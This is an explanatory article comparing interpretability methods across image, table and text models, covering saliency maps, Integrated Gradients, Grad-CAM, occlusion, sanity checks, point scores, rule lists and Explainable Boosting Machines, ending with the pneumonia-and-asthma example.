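# Interpretability methods for tabular and text models compared with those for images

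## What a model reads in an image, a table and a text

Interpretability is the part of machine learning that studies why a model gave a particular output. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A person can check the dozen parameters of a small model one by one, but a large model has billions, and nobody can work out the reason for an output just by reading them. Researchers have built many methods for finding that reason. The most familiar ones colour in a photograph to show which parts of it mattered, and few of those work unchanged on a spreadsheet of loan applicants or a page of prose.

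Much of the difficulty lies in the *input features*, the units in which a model takes in its data. These are pixels or regions for an image, columns for a table, and tokens (words or pieces of words) for a text.

### The usual models

An image reaches a model as a grid of pixels, each usually three numbers for red, green and blue. The classic image model is the convolutional network, a kind of neural network. A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before, and each number a layer produces is called an *activation*. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and computes how well the pixels at each position match each filter's pattern. The newer vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers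 that represents it. Its layers then combine these vectors through *attention*, which updates each vector with a weighted average of the others, using weights that the network computes separately for every input. In any neural network, the *gradient* of an output is the list of rates at which it would change if each number it depends on changed slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's parameters to adjust them, while some explanation methods use the gradient with respect to the pixels.

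A table holds one case per row and one property per column, and the oldest model for it is a weighted sum. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write this linear model as

y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

where each x is the value in one column, a₀ is a constant, and each coefficient k gives the direction and strength of that column's influence. Decision trees work by questions: is income below 30,000, and if so, is the applicant under 25? *Boosted trees* add up many small trees, and training fits each new tree to the errors that the sum of the earlier ones still makes.

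Boosted trees were for years the default choice for tables, and whether neural networks have overtaken them is still partly open. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared three families of models on 1,815 tables. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of them, neural networks trained on the table in question on 33.9%, and TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, on 34.5%. The three were nearly tied, but every model ran at its default settings, and newer versions of TabPFN have since appeared. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 carefully chosen tables, the better neural networks had already matched or beaten boosted trees. By November 2026 pretrained transformers led that benchmark's public leaderboard, ahead of tuned trees, according to *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026).

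The change matters for explanation because these pretrained models take in a new table's labelled rows together with the row in question and predict in a single pass, without training on the table. A prediction therefore depends on other people's rows as well as on the applicant's own columns. In the two Seldon models whose design the company has published, the network computes an embedding for each cell from that cell and two others in the same row, then applies attention alternately down the columns and along the rows.

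Text models are mostly transformers too. A large language model splits its prompt into tokens, looks up an embedding for each, passes the embeddings through layers of attention and outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To produce a paragraph, a program repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. A text classifier can have the same layers but output scores for a few labels, such as positive and negative. Models differ in how they split text into tokens. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole, so they score words instead of tokens when they compare models.

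Transformers are now used for images, tables and text, so the type of network is no longer much help in choosing an explanation method, though the input features still are.

### Pixels, columns and tokens

A table column has a name and often a unit, so a value such as "Income: 31,000 euros" is already a fact about a person, and an applicant can learn something from the explanation "income lowered the score by 12 points". Single pixels give no clue to a classifier's decision, as Mumuni and Mumuni point out, and their values also vary with noise that the eye does not register. Pixels become meaningful only when many neighbouring ones form an ear or a wheel. Heat maps work for images because the viewer groups the pixels by eye. A table has no comparable spatial layout to highlight, since its columns can be shuffled without losing any information.

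Tokens fall somewhere in between. Most words mean something alone, but the meaning shifts with the company they keep. Qin and colleagues use the sentence "He is a green hand", where the last two words together mean a beginner and neither does so separately. They measure such joint effects by masking words and comparing scores. For a pair of words the effect is

I = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

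where v is the model's score for a given output when only the words in the brackets remain visible. Suppose the score for "beginner" is 2 with both words present and 0 in the other three cases. The joint effect is then 2, and no fact about the sentence settles how much of it belongs to "green".

Even the text around a question can change these effects. One of their cases was a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt moved the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer went from right to wrong. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" as a pair barely changed.

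Images, text and tables also differ in the values their features can take. Pixel values are effectively continuous, so one can brighten a pixel by one per cent and see how the output changes, which is what a gradient measures. In a text model, there are points between the embeddings of "good" and "bad", but no token corresponds to them, so a gradient there describes inputs that nobody could type. Tables often mix categories and numbers. In Credit-G, a table of loan applicants that appears in many benchmarks, two thirds of the 21 columns hold categories and the rest hold numbers. Even among the numerical columns, a rate of change per euro can't be compared with a rate of change per year of age without rescaling. Boosted-tree models have no useful gradient anyway, because their output is flat almost everywhere and jumps wherever a value crosses one of the thresholds in the trees.

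The kinds of data also differ greatly in size. The 51 TabArena tables listed in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) have from 5 to 1,777 columns, with a median of 18. A photograph at the common input size of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels. For text, Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a limit of one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, or about 2,500 book pages by the page's rule of thumb.

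The number of inputs limits both what a method can compute and what a person can read. With 18 input columns, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to keep some and remove the rest, and a computer can try them all. Cutting the photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels still gives about 10⁵⁹ combinations, so any method that relies on combinations has to sample them or take a shortcut. A person can read a chart with eighteen bars, but can take in fifty thousand numbers only as a picture and can hardly read a million token scores in any form.

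### Terms for explanations

An *attribution* is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that divides the credit for one prediction among the features. For an image, it can be shown as a heat map called a *saliency map*. Most attribution methods need a *baseline*, a reference input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image or an average row. Most of these methods aim for attributions that add up to f(x) − f(x′), the model's output for the actual input x minus its output for the baseline x′ (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). If a credit model gives an applicant 40 points and the average applicant 55, the attributions should sum to −15, for example −12 for income, −5 for age and +2 for savings.

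This kind of attribution is a *local* explanation because it concerns one prediction. *Global* explanations describe the model's behaviour over all inputs, for example which columns its accuracy depends on most. The two can differ, since a column that hardly matters on average may decide one person's case.

*Post hoc* explanations come from a separate computation on a finished model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. An *inherently interpretable* model, such as a short decision tree or a linear model with few columns, doesn't need this step because its own calculation is simple enough to follow. Mumuni and Mumuni write that interpretable models tend to be less accurate, though the gap closes on simpler problems. Post hoc methods don't affect the model's accuracy, but their explanations may not match its calculation.

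*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other. A radiologist who sees a heat map highlighting a tumour will probably accept it, even though the network's output may have depended on a label that the scanner printed in the corner. In that case, a faithful map would highlight the label and look wrong to the radiologist. A viewer can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but faithfulness is much harder to check because it requires knowing what the network computed, and anyone who already knew that would have little need for the map.

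### What stands in for a removed input

The most natural way to learn whether an input feature mattered is to remove it and see what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this idea at the bottom of 26 existing methods, including several of the most widely used. The trouble is that most models cannot run on an incomplete input. A function of 18 columns needs 18 values. What the method needs is a function F that accepts any subset S of the features, and the simplest recipe for making one is

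F(x_S) = f(x_S, r)

which keeps the real values for the features in S and fills every other place from a set of stand-ins r. Someone has to choose r. Covert and colleagues list zeros, grey pixels, blurring, content from a generative model and averages over the data, among others. One could also train a fresh model without the feature, but that explains the fresh model.

The obvious stand-in for a missing part of an image is a grey or black patch. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and gave it to a convolutional network, which then labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were covered. The black squares themselves influenced the label, so the change did not measure the importance of what they covered. A vision transformer allows a cleaner removal,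 because a patch can simply be dropped from its list of inputs. With the same regions dropped, the transformer labelled the photograph "flatworm" or, at worst, "sea slug". It loses this advantage if the patches are covered instead of dropped. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a vision transformer that correctly finds a brain tumour in a scan but changes its answer to "healthy" when zero-valued pixels cover irrelevant regions and leave the tumour visible.

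The usual way to remove a value from a table is to replace it with a typical one, such as the average income in place of an applicant's own, and rerun the model. This is less jarring than a black square in an image, but it can still produce a row that describes nobody, such as a student with a mid-career salary. There is also disagreement over whether the typical value should come from all rows or only from similar ones. Averaging works even less well for categories. If the codes 1, 2 and 3 stand for tenant, owner and living with parents, their average is either meaningless or happens to mean "owner". The published Seldon models do fill a blank category with the average code, but they add a signal that marks the cell as missing, and half of their training tables contained blanks. Even so, a model's built-in handling of blanks can distort predictions more than plain column averages do, as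 Sridhar and colleagues found on two medical tables with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program.

Jain and colleagues treat text as the easy case because a word, unlike a pixel, can simply be deleted. But deletion can change a sentence's meaning, as when removing "green" from "He is a green hand" leaves "He is a hand". It also moves the later words to new positions, which affects their embeddings in many models. Replacing the word with a mask token or a dummy word keeps the positions, but the resulting sentence is unlike those in the model's training data, unless its training included masks.

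Sridhar and colleagues argue that the distortion caused by removing features is shallower than it looks. They replaced parts of images with black patches, words with the dummy word "UNKWORDS" and table values with column averages, then measured how far the mix of predicted classes drifted from the mix on intact inputs. A small linear correction to the model's final scores removed much of the drift, often more than retraining the model did. However, the correction is trained to restore the prediction for the intact input whatever is removed, so its target for a scan stays "tumour" even when the black patches cover the tumour. It therefore corrects a skew towards one class without settling how a missing feature should affect the prediction.

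There may be no general way to settle that. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). It can be read as the "green hand" case, where the output is 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. If the baseline is (0, 0), with both words absent, each word gets half the credit by symmetry. If the baseline is (1, 0), with "green" already present, "hand" gets all the credit. Both attributions are calculated correctly for the same model and sentence, and they differ only because of the chosen baseline.

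## Heat maps for image models

One of the earliest heat maps for neural networks shows the gradient of a class's score with respect to the pixels, which is how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Computing this map requires no baseline. Most later methods fix some weakness of the map, and several of them use a baseline to do so.

### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

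Karen Simonyan and colleagues introduced the gradient map for image classifiers, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, set out the reasoning behind it. Close to a given photograph x₀, the network behaves much like a linear model,

f(x) ≈ w·x + b

where f is the score for one class and the weights w are the gradient at x₀. They do the same job as the coefficients in a linear model of a table, except that they hold only for images very close to this one. Each pixel has three weights, one per colour, and the map shows the largest of them in absolute value:

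S(i, j) = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

The whole calculation takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled, because the gradient of a deep network can jump about between images that look identical. SmoothGrad averages the speckle away. It adds random noise to the photograph N times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

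SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σₙ ∇f(x + gₙ)

Here ∇f is the gradient and each gₙ is a fresh draw of normally distributed noise. In a linear model the noise would change nothing, since the gradient is the same at every input.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Both maps can miss a pixel that mattered if the score has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network so small that it has a single input:

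f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard component of image networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If x changes from a baseline of 0 to an actual input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 because of x. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so a gradient map would assign x zero importance. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, doesn't help, because 2 × 0 is 0.

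The scores of large networks level off in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the score that Inception V4, a convolutional network, gives to the correct class as a photograph fades in from the baseline. The score rises sharply early on and then barely changes. Once the photograph is at full strength, small changes to its pixels have almost no effect on the score.

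Integrated Gradients therefore collects gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, at α = 1 the photograph, and in between a blend of the two. In the one-input example the blend has the value 2α. The gradient is 1 during the first half of the path, while 2α is below 1, and 0 during the second half. The integral is therefore 1/2, and

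IG = (2 − 0) × 1/2 = 1

which is the whole change in output. With many pixels, the attributions likewise add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced blends. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. If the attributions don't add up to the difference between the two scores, as completeness requires, the program needs more steps.

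Completeness does not determine how the credit is divided among the pixels, because other paths from the baseline to the photograph give the same total as the straight line. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller value, so it gets all the credit. If x₁ is raised to 1 before x₂ is raised to 3, the output changes only while x₂ is rising, so x₂ gets all the credit. Averaging over this order and the reverse gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. They admit that choosing between its answer and the half-and-half one is "somewhat subjective".

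### How the baseline changes the map

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image as the baseline. Its score is close to zero, so the attributions add up to nearly the photograph's whole score. The black image also contains no object that could leave traces in the map. A low score alone would not be enough, because imperceptible changes to a photograph of a microscope can bring its score for "elephant" down to zero. If that altered photograph were the baseline, the map could pick up artefacts of the microscope.

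With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is 0 wherever the photograph is black, so those pixels stay blank however much the network relied on them. In one example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". A baseline of any other single colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. The consequences can be worse in a table. If the baseline is a row of zeros, a patient with a blood sugar reading of 0 gets an attribution of 0 for blood sugar, although such a level would be fatal.

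Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the baseline avoids the blind spot for one colour but favours fine detail. In a patch of clear sky, the blurred pixels almost equal the original ones, so the sky fades from the map. Edges, feathers and fur change more when blurred, so they receive more of the credit. Maps made with black and blurred baselines can look so different that a reader could easily think they came from two different networks.

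A baseline of random noise avoids this bias toward detail. Some noise pixels will match the photograph by chance and score zero, but averaging the maps over many noise images evens this out. Another option is to set every pixel to whichever extreme is farther from its actual value. Every pixel then differs from the baseline, but the baseline resembles a photographic negative in which the object is still visible, so it hardly represents "nothing there". Some researchers instead average the maps for a black and a white baseline, and *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) presents a technique that doesn't require setting a baseline.

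### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM traces a model's output back to the last convolutional layer rather than to the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a *feature map*, a small grid of activations showing where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. Filters in this layer tend to respond to parts of objects, and the layers after it often discard position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore expected it to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail.

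The method first gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score y over the map's Z cells:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose one feature map marks pointed ears and another marks floppy ears, and their weights for the class "cat" are 0.5 and −0.3. A cell on the cat's head, with activations of 4 and 0, gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. A cell on a dog's head, with activations of 0 and 5, gets −0.3 × 5 = −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. A program then stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and colours it in.

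Selvaraju and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" covered only the cat, and the map for "boxer" only the dog. They compared these maps with those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps are much sharper, but those for the cat and the dog were nearly identical. Multiplying the two kinds of map gives Guided Grad-CAM, whose map for "tiger cat" showed the cat's stripes and left out the dog.

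Working so late in the network makes the map coarse. It had 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and has 7 by 7 in many newer ones, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard input. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues argue in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) that averaging the gradient further degrades the map when the object is small. Suppose a brain tumour fills one of 49 cells, and the gradient for the feature map that detects it is 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. The average is about 0.02, so a feature map with a gradient of only 0.05 in every cell would get more than twice the weight.

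One heat-map method keeps a separate weight for each cell and combines layers of different resolution. On brain scans, the hottest point of its maps fell on the tumour 71% more often than with the best earlier method tested. The gain was smaller for everyday photographs, where the objects are larger.

### Covering parts of the image

*Occlusion* needs only the network's inputs and outputs, whereas all the methods so far need access to its internals to compute gradients. A program slides a grey or black square across the image, reruns the network at each position and records how far the probability of the class falls. On the photograph of the cat and dog, the resulting map looked much like the Grad-CAM map but took far longer to compute.

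Occlusion can miss duplicated evidence. If the network can recognise a cat from either eye, covering one eye changes nothing and neither eye appears on the map. RISE makes this less likely by covering many places at once. It multiplies the photograph by thousands of random masks and scores each pixel p as

R(p) = (1/(N·m)) Σₙ f(x ⊙ Mₙ) Mₙ(p)

where Mₙ(p) is 1 if mask n leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, x ⊙ Mₙ is the masked photograph, N is the number of masks and m is the share of masks that leave a pixel visible. R(p) is thus roughly the average score over all the masked images in which p could be seen. If that average is 0.6 for a pixel on the cat's eye and 0.4 for a pixel on the wall behind it, the eye comes out hotter. LIME, a method used on tables as well, fits a small linear model to masked images of this kind.

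Masking methods have to replace the pixels they remove, and the replacement can itself affect the prediction. Black patches made the network of Jain and colleagues label a flatworm a crossword puzzle, and occlusion and RISE create such patches by design.

Researchers often grade a heat map by replacing its highest-ranked pixels and measuring how quickly the model's score falls, and the choice of replacement can decide which of these methods looks best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) works out the best possible ranking for a linear model. Setting a pixel to zero removes its weight times its value from the score, so Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input do best. Adding random noise to a pixel instead changes the score by the pixel's weight times the noise, regardless of the pixel's value, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad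 do best. A bright pixel with a small weight can therefore rank high on the first kind of map and low on the second. Both are right about the linear model, because the first measures how much the pixel contributed to the score and the second measures how sensitive the score is to it.

### Why the maps are so easy to read

These methods rely on neighbouring pixels usually belonging to the same object, a property of photographs that tables and text lack. A square patch therefore hides part of one object rather than a random mix of unrelated details, and a grid of 49 cells still makes sense when a program stretches it over 50,176 pixels.

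Pixel values also vary continuously. A photograph of a bird still shows the same bird after a little noise is added, as SmoothGrad requires. An image halfway between that photograph and a black image shows the same scene in dimmer light, so the gradients that Integrated Gradients collects there still relate to a bird.

Viewers interpret a heat map by eye, which can mislead them. Someone who sees a red patch over a beak immediately concludes that the network relied on the beak, whether or not it did. Picard and colleagues note that researchers at first judged these methods mostly by looking at the maps, which left plenty of room for confirmation bias.

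### Scrambling the network

A simple way to test whether a heat map depends on the network is to destroy what the network has learned and see if the map changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down until all the learned weights were gone. After each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals, using the rank order of the pixels and two measures of visual similarity. They also randomized individual layers while leaving the others intact, and ran the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

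In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They illustrate their concern with CT scans that have randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations are the same with shuffled and true diagnoses, those explanations don't show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

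Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the researchers scrambled the model's weights, even after they had scrambled every layer. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation map looked different but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomizing the model's weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value still resembled the original. When the comparison included signs, however, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This pattern follows from the formula, which in a linear model multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by its weight. With a black baseline and random weights, the result is the photograph multiplied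 by noise. The signs are meaningless, but bright areas still tend to get large values and black areas get zero, so a map of absolute values still shows a bird.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. To explain the resemblance, they analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the filter is random.

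In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the images might explain why trained and random networks produce similar maps. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, and ImageNet photographs often have one object in the middle. Even a random network will respond mostly to that object, so if its map resembles the trained network's, both maps may be correct.

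They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should respond to something different from what a random one does:

- They erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition.
- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the image from one particular group, here the espresso.

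On these tasks, trained and random networks produced different maps with Guided Backpropagation as well as with the plain gradient. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's map was positive only over the espresso, while a random network's map covered both.

Yona and Greenfeld's reply relies on example maps that the reader judges by eye, and it covers only two methods and one kind of test, scrambling the weights. It shows that Guided Backpropagation can reflect what a network has learned. But for an ordinary photograph of one central object, the map looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Their broader point is harder to dismiss. If both methods pass once the task is suitable, the test is too weak to show which of them is better.

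It can still identify bad methods. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used it in their 2026 comparison and found that maps computed from activations without gradients barely changed when they scrambled the network's final classifier. Such maps cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

The scrambling experiments, like most early work on heat maps, used convolutional networks. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks: ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and seven vision transformers and hybrids. All of them received the same 1,000 photographs. One of the tests counts a hit when the hottest pixel of the map lies inside a rectangle around the object. The objects are mostly large and central, so a randomly chosen pixel already scores 0.61. These are the hit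 rates for the six main methods described above, with the average time per map over all eight networks:

| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (standard vision transformer) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
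| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 11.0 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

(SmoothGrad computes several gradients and should take longer than the plain gradient, so differences of a hundredth of a second mean little here.)

The ranking of the methods changed a lot between networks. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network and correlated the rankings for every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere and 0 would mean no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17.

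The problem is clearest with Grad-CAM, which dropped from first place on ResNet-50 to last on EfficientViT-B2. EfficientViT uses a linear form of attention that needs less computation and lets every position in the last layer draw on the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues found that activations in that layer are much more evenly spread than in Swin, a transformer on which Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00. The map still has a sharp peak, but often in the wrong place. Grad-CAM++, a refinement that replaces the simple average of gradients with a ratio of higher derivatives, fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16. When every patch can influence every other, the denominator of that ratio can come close to zero, which makes the weights very large.

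High hit rates also make the maps look more accurate than they are. For six of the methods, Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of total heat that fell within the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. Grad-CAM had a perfect hit rate on Swin but scored 0.51 on this measure, so about half the heat lay outside the object.

A map can fit the object exactly without being faithful. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful map for it would highlight the snow and fail both of these tests. The benchmark also measured faithfulness more directly, by altering pixels and comparing the change in output with the attributions, but every method scored close to zero and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Its rankings therefore reflect how well the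 methods find objects more than how well they explain networks. The eight networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the type of network may not account for the whole difference.

Transformers have attention weights, which convolutional networks lack, and these can also be used to make heat maps. *Attention rollout* multiplies the weights through the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final output. Of the eight networks, only ViT-B/16 has the structure this method requires, and it scored 0.64 there, barely above chance. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) point out in *There is More to Attention* that rollout also ignores the output layer, so it gives the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Their class-specific method multiplies the attention values by their gradients for the chosen class and filters out weak values only after combining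 the layers.

Ayyar and colleagues compared seven methods on vision transformers, using photographs of Mexican buildings among other images. Grad-CAM came last on the buildings when they removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the score fell, although it had the best hit rate on ViT-B/16 in the benchmark. The differences in images and tests may be enough to explain this. But results also depend on how a program applies Grad-CAM to a transformer, which has no final convolutional layer to use. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much the map changes when the photograph changes very slightly, and their measure fell from 1.94 to 0.27 when they switched to another implementation and another layer of ViT-B/16.

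## Models for tables that people can read directly

For tabular data, one can often train an inherently interpretable model, which avoids the need to check a separate explanation. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy.

### Point scores, trees and rule lists

Logistic regression turns the weighted sum of a linear model into a probability p. The sum, or score, stands for the log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so

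p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, −2 means about 12% and +2 about 88%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the other columns contain.

A person can follow this sum but needs a calculator if the coefficients are numbers like 0.37 and −1.82. A point score restricts the coefficients to small whole numbers, most of them zero. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a five-line score for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and three lines about earlier arrests can add a point each. A 45-year-old with no earlier arrests therefore scores −1, a risk of 11.9%, and a 22-year-old with none scores 1, a risk of 50%.

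RiskSLIM, the program that produced this score, looks for whole numbers from −10 to 10 that minimize

average loss + λ × (number of non-zero coefficients)

where the loss measures how badly the predictions fit the training data and λ is the price of one more line. Simply rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression is much easier, but according to Rudin it tends to give inaccurate scores.

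Short decision trees and rule lists make predictions by checking conditions instead of adding numbers. Another of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules that predicts arrest within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors.

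Most tree programs pick one question at a time, taking the one that helps most at that point, so they can end up with 200 conditions where five would have been enough. CORELS, which produced the three rules, searches for the best list as a whole and adds a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule stays only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

### Sums of curves

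A linear model gives the step from age 20 to 21 the same effect as the step from 80 to 81. A *generalized additive model* drops this restriction and gives each column its own curve f:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant. The columns still contribute separately, so a person can plot each curve and see everything the model does with that column. Older additive models use smooth curves called splines. The *Explainable Boosting Machine*, or EBM, builds its curves from small decision trees, and Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, set out the basic procedure. With the current default settings from the documentation page InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, it runs roughly as follows:

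1. The program sorts the values of each numerical column into at most 1,024 bins, with about the same number of rows in each. All curves start at zero.
2. It fits a tiny tree to the model's current errors, using the first column only. The tree has two leaves, so it asks a single question, such as whether age is above 70.
3. It multiplies the tree's output by a learning rate of 0.04 and adds the result to the column's curve. If the errors average +0.10 above age 70 and −0.05 below, the curve rises by 0.004 on one side and falls by 0.002 on the other.
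4. It recalculates the errors, moves on to the next column and keeps cycling through the table until the predictions for held-out rows stop improving.
5. It freezes these curves and ranks the pairs of columns by how much of the remaining error each could explain. It then fits the best pairs in the same way. A table with 18 columns gets about 16 pairs.
6. It adds up all the trees for each column. Since every tree gives one number per bin, thousands of them collapse into a single lookup table.

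The program does all this on 16 random subsets of the rows and averages the results. The spread between the results provides error bars for the curves.

The steps are tiny so that, when two columns carry similar information, alternating between them divides the credit. A large first step would give all the credit to whichever column came first. Since February 2024, the default procedure has also included greedy steps, which go to the most useful column instead of the next one in order. InterpretML's documentation warns that this can change the curves.

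A pair term is a function of two columns, so a heat map can display it. Unlike a saliency map, this heat map shows part of the model's actual calculation.

### Pneumonia and asthma

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model of this type on 46 columns of data about pneumonia patients. It has 46 curves and 10 pair terms, and it predicts the risk of death. Take an 86-year-old with a temperature of 42°C. The constant is about −2.20, which corresponds to the average risk of roughly 10%. The age curve gives +0.35 at 86, and the temperature curve gives about +1.00 for so high a fever. If the other 54 terms happen to cancel out, the score is

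−2.20 + 0.35 + 1.00 = −0.85

and the risk is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or 30%. At age 40 the age curve gives −0.27 instead. The score is then −1.47 and the risk 19%, leaving aside the few pair terms that involve age. The contributions form an attribution that needs no further computation, because they are the very numbers the model added up.

The data came from a mid-1990s project to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.) But another program in the project that learned readable rules had found that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die.

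Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have sent home patients who needed that treatment to survive.

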